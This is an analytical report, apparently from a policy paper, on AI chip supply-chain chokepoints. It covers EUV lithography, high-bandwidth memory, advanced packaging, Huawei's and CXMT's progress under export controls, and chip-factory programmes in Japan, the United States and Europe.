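To get these figures, Epoch AI first estimated the total supply of each component. For wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for instance, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC made 90 per cent of the total, the world produced about 445,000. Epoch AI measured HBM supply in dollars, using the memory makers' figures for market size. It took CoWoS capacity from analysts' reports because TSMC does not publish it.

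It then multiplied the number of chips each designer sold by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each chip. It added material for chips that fail in production and for Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock, and allowed for the weeks between using a component and shipping the chip. Because many inputs are uncertain, it ran the calculation repeatedly with different values and reported the middle result.

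The packaging estimate is the least certain because TSMC's capacity almost doubled during 2025. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the four designers' share was only 80 to 85 per cent after the expansion. But an error of that size is small compared with the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

Because of this difference, a designer that runs short of wafers can outbid companies that make phone or PC chips, but one that runs short of HBM has to outbid other AI companies, because almost nobody else buys it. Wafers have become harder to get since then. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes were both in short supply, and Nvidia and Apple had most of the advanced capacity. Amazon had managed to get additional capacity.

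### EUV lithography

ASML's machines make extreme-ultraviolet light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, which turn into a hot plasma. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation, so it can print much finer patterns. Dina (2026) notes in *xLight EUV bet* that each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and ships in pieces.

Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the process takes place in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors each lose about 30 per cent of the light that reaches them, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰). The source must be very bright, or the machine prints too few wafers to pay for itself. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth, and ASML gets them from a single German company, Carl Zeiss.

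ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale in large numbers until 2019. In the meantime, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography market, gave up on EUV. ASML continued with help from its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which in 2012 bought shares in the company and helped to pay for its research. A competitor today would have to repeat that work, find an optics supplier equivalent to Zeiss, and sell to a handful of chipmakers that already have ASML machines and would lose too much money if they stopped production to test another kind.

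No company outside China is close to selling a complete alternative to ASML's EUV machines. xLight, an American start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, was in talks in June 2026 to raise $350 million. It wants to replace the tin droplets that now produce EUV light with a laser driven by a particle accelerator. The laser would supply light to ASML's lithography machines, although Dina describes it as a bet to break ASML's monopoly. Liang reports in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (2026) that xLight wants to provide light as a shared utility and is seeking an agreement with ASML. If it succeeds, chip factories could depend on an American supplier of light as well as a Dutch supplier of machines, and EUV would be no easier for another country to copy.

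xLight says its laser could reach wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, which could print even finer patterns. The mirrors in ASML's machines only work near 13.5 nanometres, however, so using shorter wavelengths would require new optics. Li (2026), in *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*, describes another start-up with a more direct challenge, but it has yet to show that it can print chips in a factory.

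China has the strongest motive to build a complete machine, but the 15-watt light source from Shanghai is far weaker than the roughly 500-watt sources in ASML's production machines.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM starts as ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM. The manufacturer thins them, stacks 8, 12 or more on top of each other and connects them with tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias. A stack can exchange 1,024 bits with the processor at once, as Lapedus explains in *High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Is Sold Out. So What's Next?*, while an ordinary memory module handles 64.

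One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If 99 per cent of layers are good, about 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks work (0.99¹²). If only 95 per cent are good, the figure drops to 54 per cent, and the manufacturer throws away many good chips along with the bad ones. The stack also has to pass the chip designer's tests. Samsung, already one of the world's largest memory makers, needed more than a year to pass Nvidia's tests with its 12-layer HBM3E, the version used in Blackwell chips.

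A newcomer would first have to learn to make good DRAM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce more than 90 per cent of it. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start up, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The main challenger is China's CXMT. Otherwise, competition consists of Samsung and Micron taking business from SK Hynix.

Memory has also become the biggest expense in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 per cent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Allowing for uncertainty in HBM costs alone, the ranges are 48 to 56 per cent and 60 to 67 per cent, so the rise is still clear. The ranges would overlap only if every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction. The four designers' total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted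 for about $20 billion of the increase.

In 2026 the shortage spread to the rest of the economy. All three makers have prioritised HBM over ordinary DRAM, and CSIS reports a projection that data centres will use about 70 per cent of the world's memory output this year. In June, American trade associations for carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others asked the Trump administration to act.

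SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, October 2026). Its chief executive said in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). SK Hynix benefits from these forecasts because customers who believe them sign long contracts at high prices. Investors seem less certain. The company's shares lost about half their value between the middle of the year and late October, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow.

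The company could afford to expand faster. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it plans to spend on new capacity in the whole year. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, largely from one-off investment gains. More money cannot speed up construction much, and CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts little relief from SK Hynix's new plants before late 2027. Memory makers have also been through gluts that destroyed their profits, and *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that they remain wary of building too much. The shortage is therefore partly due to the incumbents' caution, which a newcomer with the technology could exploit by taking more risk.

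### Advanced packaging

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC has to position processors and memory stacks very precisely and keep everything flat as it heats and cools. Packaging is only about 15 per cent of component costs, but a mistake can ruin the processor and memory as well.

A packaging firm with a lower success rate than TSMC would find it hard to compete on price. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98 per cent of TSMC's packages work. If a rival managed 90 per cent and every failure destroyed the whole package, its components for each working chip would cost about 9 per cent more than TSMC's. To offset that, the rival would have to charge about 54 per cent less than TSMC for each packaging attempt.

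Packaging capacity can grow quickly. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to analyst figures used by Epoch AI. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market expectations of at least 200,000 in 2027 and says suppliers need seven to nine months or more to deliver the equipment. This wait is a small fraction of the time it takes to build a memory factory.

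Intel is the strongest challenger to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Its EMIB technology places small silicon bridges only where two chips meet, instead of a large sheet of silicon under the whole package. *Intel takes aim at TSMC's CoWoS lead with EMIB-T* (Wang, 2026) describes the newest version as a direct challenge to CoWoS.

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that he welcomed the extra flexibility from competitors (Liu, 2026, *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*). He had good reason to, since a packaging shortage was keeping customers from buying more of TSMC's wafers. But TSMC does not intend to give up the packaging business. Two weeks later, *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel* (Chen, 2026) described its work on a method similar to Intel's EMIB. Specialist packaging companies that work with TSMC are also expanding (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS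 capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

### Capacity that is already sold

A newcomer with a good chip may be unable to get it made, because larger companies have reserved factory capacity. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that memory makers had already finished many of their negotiations for 2027.

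No start-up can reserve supplies on Nvidia's scale. Its commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than four times the value of all HBM sold worldwide in 2025, though the commitments may cover several years and other kinds of memory. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that its total commitments to suppliers and customers were $540 billion by November. Nvidia has also agreed with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the boards that chip packages sit on.

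The difficulty for a start-up is timing. If it begins designing a chip in early 2027, it will need memory and packaging in about 2029. To be sure of getting them, it may have to sign a contract in 2027 or 2028, before it has a working chip or any customers. If the chip is late, the start-up still has to pay. If an Nvidia chip is late, Nvidia can use the memory in another product, but a start-up with only one product may go bankrupt. Suppliers therefore prefer to deal with Nvidia.

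Advance orders keep competitors out, but they also reduce the risk of building new factories. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even its EUV machines. New lines increase the world's supply, but the companies that pay for them will probably get most of the output. If demand for AI fell sharply, buyers might try to cancel or resell the capacity they had reserved, and newcomers could then get capacity much sooner than forecasts suggest.

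### Which stage could open up first

The table ranks the stages by how long a well-funded company with related experience would need to become a serious supplier. The times are rough judgements based on cases such as Cerebras and ASML.

| Stage | Time to enter | Strongest challenger in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 1–3 years | Intel | High yields in volume production |
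| Chip design | 2–4 years | Google | Customers and reserved capacity |
| Programming tools | 3–5 years | Google, AMD | Existing CUDA code and habits |
| High-bandwidth memory | 5–10 years | CXMT | Experience with DRAM and stacking |
| Design software | about 10 years | Chinese toolmakers | Data from foundries |
| Leading-edge foundry | 10 years or more | Samsung, Intel | Yields and customers' trust |
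| EUV lithography | 15 years or more | Chinese developers | Light source, mirrors and their suppliers |

Samsung and Intel could win foundry customers much sooner than the table suggests, because they have already done most of the work needed to enter the business. China may also enter memory and lithography sooner than the table suggests, because it started years ago and its government will accept losses that a private company could not.

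Packaging is likely to be the first stage to open up to new suppliers. Intel has the technology, the equipment arrives within a year, and customers who cannot get enough from TSMC have a reason to try Intel. Their interest may fade if TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month, which would end the shortage and leave TSMC with most of the market. The memory shortage could also end without much change in market share, because nearly all the new factories that will make HBM belong to the same three companies.

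A government that wants to count AI chips at a stage with few suppliers would therefore be unwise to rely on packaging. If Intel and the specialist packagers win much of the packaging business, TSMC's packaging records will cover a smaller share of the world's chips. Its wafer records should stay useful for longer, and they also cover processors without HBM, such as Cerebras's.

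## China's domestic chip supply chain

TSMC's records would not include the processors that Chinese foundries make. China is the only country trying to build an AI chip industry that could survive without American and allied suppliers. Its companies now work at every stage, from chip design to lithography machines, but each stage still uses foreign equipment or components.

### Many designers, one shortage

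Huawei's Ascend accelerators provide about four-fifths of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers supply. Cambricon, which started in 2016, is Huawei's best-known domestic rival and is popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alibaba designs chips for its own cloud, much as Google does. Moore Threads started in 2020 under a former head of Nvidia's business in China, and MetaX started the same year under former AMD engineers.

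American rules keep Chinese AI chip companies from having their best chips made at TSMC, so they compete for the same Chinese wafers and memory. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and a smaller firm, Iluvatar CoreX, all raised their prices because memory had become expensive. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is close to the price of Nvidia's B300, which has almost seven times the peak speed.

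The designers also need software. Huawei's CANN dates from 2018 and is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese AI companies now have a strong reason to help improve CANN, since they cannot get enough Nvidia chips.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

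SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. A single DUV exposure cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart. To make finer patterns, SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits one layer's design between several masks and prints them in turn, so that later lines fall in the gaps between earlier ones.

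Each extra pass has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each is another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each pass succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). About 95 per cent of chips would survive with one EUV pass per layer, but only about 82 per cent with four DUV passes per layer. The extra passes also take machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers.

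According to Epoch AI's *Huawei's roadmap to 2031* (2026), SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage until 2030.

A high rate of flaws affects large chips most. If 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the same rate of flaws would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. The share would be about 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two processor dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. It would be about 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres, the size of each die in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working ones from each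 wafer. As a result, the Ascend 950 is rated at about 0.5 of an H100, compared with 0.8 for the 910C.

SMIC can make enough wafers for Huawei's AI chips even with poor yields. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month by 2026, and calls this conservative. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35 per cent work, each wafer supplies about 25 chips at two dies per chip, so making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of that capacity. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

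### The memory limit and how Huawei got round it

The supply of high-bandwidth memory has limited Huawei more than the supply of wafers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues used memory supply to forecast how many Ascend chips China could make in 2026. They expected CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips, though they estimated up to 300,000. SMIC could have supplied the processors for more than 5 million chips.

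Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before American controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. That was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei unable to make even a million chips in 2026.

That forecast now looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table groups these chips by the source of their memory, and its last column converts the numbers into computing power using the ratings of 0.5 and 0.8.

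| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

SemiAnalysis was about right on how many chips Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could support, but partly by luck. Epoch AI assumes a version of Huawei's 950DT that needs only four HBM stacks, so the Chinese memory maker CXMT seems to have made fewer than 2 million stacks. SemiAnalysis's overall forecast failed because the foreign stockpile lasted longer than expected and Huawei designed a chip that needs no HBM.

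Huawei's 950PR chip probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. This memory holds as much data as the 910C's but delivers it at half the speed. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the model processes the user's text. Memory speed matters less at this stage because the model does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models.

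If these estimates are right, two-thirds of Huawei's chips in 2026 contain Chinese memory. A year earlier, engineers who took apart a 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and processor dies from TSMC. The estimates for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI based them on unexplained revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

### CXMT learns to make HBM

CXMT has only just begun to make HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Estimates of how much of its HBM works have risen during 2026:

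- In June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, put the yield of its older HBM3 at about 25 per cent. They assumed that 35 per cent of the memory chips work and that 70 per cent of stacks survive assembly.
- In October, Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relayed a Reuters report of 20 to 30 per cent for HBM3E, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.
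- On 5 December, 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of 40 per cent. The bank said mass production had begun in November and expected a yield of 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027.

A rise in yield from 25 to 40 per cent would give CXMT 60 per cent more memory from the same wafers. But the latest figure describes only the first weeks of production. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT has probably started production, but not yet in significant quantities.

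CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM, because ordinary memory currently earns it more and holds over three times as many bits per wafer. At the end of 2025, the company used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they expect the Chinese government to push for it. The plans in CXMT's prospectus for its stock-market listing don't mention HBM.

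### How far behind Huawei is likely to stay

Epoch AI's figure for Huawei, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, includes chips with any kind of memory. Epoch AI also forecasts how much computing power Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a better test of an independent supply chain.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's AI chip production from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. Epoch AI then divides Huawei's total supply by the memory in each chip.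 It does a similar calculation for Nvidia, which it expects to use about half of the world's HBM in 2026.

Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei makes about 0.5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM, but its newer chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's.

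This calculation slightly understates China's position because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to about 2 per cent. Huawei also does better in memory speed, which matters for running models. On that measure, its chips with Chinese HBM supply 1.4 per cent as much as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

The forecast for 2028 does not depend much on CXMT's yield. If CXMT made three times as much usable HBM as Epoch AI expects, Huawei would reach about 3 per cent. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 per cent.

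Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, distant chips have to share connections, so its speed depends on whether the software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well this works.

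The percentages can also make China's future output seem smaller than it is. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China's memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce chips equivalent to between 12 and 18 million H100s. That is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what it is likely to ship in 2026. Even if the percentage reassures governments that want to stay ahead of China, any government trying to count the world's AI chips would have to find millions of Chinese ones.

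### Signs of faster progress

Huawei reportedly expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. That is a lot for a company that cannot use TSMC, although Nvidia takes in that much in less than ten days. Huawei's prices have risen so much that its revenue is currently a poor guide to its output.

Huawei has also brought its next chip forward. In 2025 it planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap*. A year later it split the 960 into two versions and promised the first, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that at the event where Huawei announced the new date, it admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

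The 960DT will make the memory shortage worse. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's estimate. The Chinese HBM that went into 240,000 of those chips in 2026 would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. If the new chip doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei promises in its roadmap, it will be roughly as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

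Much of the memory in Huawei's 960DT may not be Chinese. In early November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the chip would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company may sell to China. Huawei had reportedly told some customers this and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities, but it is consistent with a Shenzhen broker's statement that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If each stack holds 36 gigabytes, a 960DT needs eight stacks, which would cost about $32,000 at that price.

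The 960DT's early launch is good evidence that Huawei can design chips quickly, but it only weakly supports the claim that China can make them without foreign parts. The report came out before Morgan Stanley's more hopeful estimate for CXMT. If CXMT's yield improves as the bank expects, Huawei may need less foreign memory by late 2027.

Huawei is also developing its own HBM. In November 2026 a chip conference programme revealed a Huawei design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard, according to Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026). Huawei will present the design in February 2027. It bonds five whole wafers, so the company cannot pick out the good chips before stacking them. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of the chips on each wafer worked, about 59 per cent of the stacks would. It is unclear how close the design is to commercial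 production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

### The machines still come from abroad

China's chip supply chain is not yet independent of foreign governments. SMIC's DUV machines come from ASML, and CXMT has relied on equipment from American and Japanese companies. Both stockpiled machines before restrictions took effect. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American controls about six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment.

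Chinese toolmakers are trying to close this gap. SiCarrier, which has close ties to Huawei, copies foreign machines and has raised $2.8 billion. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace, and China still makes only a handful a year.

Huawei hopes to get round its lithography limits by stacking two or more layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using transistors that SMIC can already print or nearly can. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, had 54 per cent more transistors per unit area and used 41 per cent less power.

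AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips because their dies are larger and both layers have to work. If 70 per cent of phone-sized dies are good, about half of all two-layer stacks will work, but with dies of 800 square millimetres only between 1 and 2 per cent will. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors with much denser layers in 2028.

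LogicFolding could create a new chokepoint. The machines that bond the layers come mainly from a few companies, such as Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, and export controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Governments that want to slow Huawei after 2030 could restrict the machines now. However, the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own version in March 2026, so a ban might also help Naura find customers.

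### Did American controls cause the programme?

Huang's argument that export controls created China's chip industry is partly a claim about timing, so dates help to test it.

| Year | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip investment fund | |
| 2016 | CXMT and Cambricon start up | |
| 2018 | Huawei announces its first Ascend chips and releases CANN | |
| 2019 | Second national fund | Restrictions on sales to Huawei |
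| 2020 | | Rule that stops TSMC from making Huawei's chips |
| 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| 2024 | Third national fund | Controls on HBM |

The state funding, the main memory company and Huawei's AI chips all came before the export controls. The memory company, CXMT, already had strong backing from local officials. In 2016, investment funds owned by the city of Hefei put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for its first phase, and they kept their shares through almost a decade of losses. Those losses totalled about 37 billion yuan by the time CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025. Much of its early technology came from the patents, documents and former employees of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

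Before the controls, Huawei had little reason to make its own chips. TSMC manufactured the first Ascend 910, using EUV machines. Huawei's spending on factories rose sharply only after it lost access to TSMC and Washington restricted chipmaking machines. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has said that controls and supply problems forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. This account suits Xu because it makes Huawei look resilient and the controls look futile, but the spending figures support it.

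HBM is probably the clearest case of the controls encouraging domestic production. CXMT makes more money from ordinary memory, and Chinese chip designers would prefer Samsung's or SK Hynix's HBM if they could get it. Without the controls, CXMT would have had little commercial reason to start making HBM3E in 2026 with a yield of 40 per cent or less.

The controls pushed an existing programme from designing chips into making them. They also sharply cut its output. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM. Huang is right that the controls gave Chinese suppliers a reason to improve, but defenders of the controls are also right that China has far fewer AI chips because of them, at least for now.

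### Beijing's measures against foreign chips

Beijing kept discouraging the use of foreign chips in 2025 even as Washington relaxed its restrictions, which suggests that those restrictions were not the main reason for China's efforts. In July, shortly after Washington promised to license Nvidia's H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November, officials had reportedly told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects in their early stages.

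Beijing has been more welcoming to foreign components than to finished foreign chips. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but according to SemiAnalysis it did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Chinese designers need foreign memory to finish their own chips, whereas finished Nvidia chips compete with those chips. This looks more like a policy to protect domestic chip designers than a simple reaction to American bans.

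These measures leave China with less computing power while Huawei and its rivals cannot meet demand. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, and the government has not always been strict with these companies.

### Huawei's customers abroad

Huawei has sold few AI chips outside China so far. The most important test is Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would use Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. That same month, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules.

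Malaysia has since returned to the idea. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported in September that the country was considering the 910C for a project worth about $494 million, meant to keep national data under domestic control, but had not announced a supplier. If half the money were spent on chips at $20,000 each (both figures are invented), Malaysia would get about 12,000, less than 1 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026.

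An order of that size would matter more politically than commercially. It would give some support to David Sacks's warning about the spread of Chinese technology. But the 910C relies on foreign memory and many of its processor dies came from TSMC, so the order would not yet be an export from an independent supply chain.

Every chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese customers, who already cannot buy enough. Beijing might accept that for a few prestigious contracts. Huawei probably won't be able to export large numbers of chips until CXMT makes much more HBM, or until Huawei finds foreign buyers for chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR.

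## Chip programmes in other countries

Many governments besides China's are funding their own chip industries. None is yet building a source of AI chips that current controls could not reach, although some are adding factories that matter for how the controls work.

The programmes take three forms. Japan and the United States are paying for factories that can make the most advanced chips, and the European Union wants to do the same. South Korea, India, the EU and the United Kingdom support companies that design chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates mostly buy chips, or host data centres that foreign companies equip with chips.

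A country can add a chip producer only by building a factory, because new chip designers mostly compete with existing ones for the same wafers, memory and packaging. A data centre in Riyadh changes where chips are and who can use them, but not how many the world makes. A factory adds little AI computing power unless it can print very fine patterns, which most government-subsidised factories cannot do.

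### New factories

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to build a leading-edge foundry from scratch. It plans to start making 2-nanometre chips for customers at a factory in Hokkaido between October 2027 and March 2028. The Japanese government had provided 2.6 trillion yen by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The company's capital is 425 billion yen, of which at least 150 billion came from a government agency, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026).

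By July, Rapidus had EUV machines running and a prototype 2-nanometre transistor, but none of its 60 potential customers had committed to a large order, according to James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. In October it signed up 17 partners, including the American design software company Synopsys, to help customers design chips for its factory. Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, quote an executive at a TSMC customer who fears that the company could not return to TSMC if Rapidus failed after it had switched. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects Rapidus to find customers among companies whose orders are too small to get capacity at TSMC. AI chip start-ups are in that position, so a new foundry could also keep more chip designers in business.

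Even a small leading-edge foundry could make a lot of AI chips. Suppose Rapidus produced 10,000 wafers a month, used them all for AI processors, and half of the dies worked (all invented figures). A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, and a chip like Nvidia's B300 uses two, so each wafer would supply about 16 accelerators, for a total of 1.9 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million much slower accelerators in 2026. But each of the Rapidus-made accelerators would need eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so Rapidus's customers would have to buy about 15 million stacks a year from the same three companies as everyone else.

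The United States has spent more. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. TSMC raised its planned spending there to $165 billion in March 2025. That October it showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell processors made there, though the processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

In August 2025 the US government also became a shareholder in Intel, whose exports it regulates. It took 9.9 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money already promised to Intel but not yet paid. The government has no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

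Europe is further behind. The EU's first Chips Act, adopted in 2023, aimed to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent by 2030, but the EU still accounts for less than 10 per cent of production, according to the European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Companies and governments have committed more than €52 billion to factories under the act. Yet the European Commission acknowledges in its *Proposal for a Regulation (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) that the EU still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. Intel cancelled a large German factory in July 2025, and the plant that TSMC is building in Dresden will make older kinds of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

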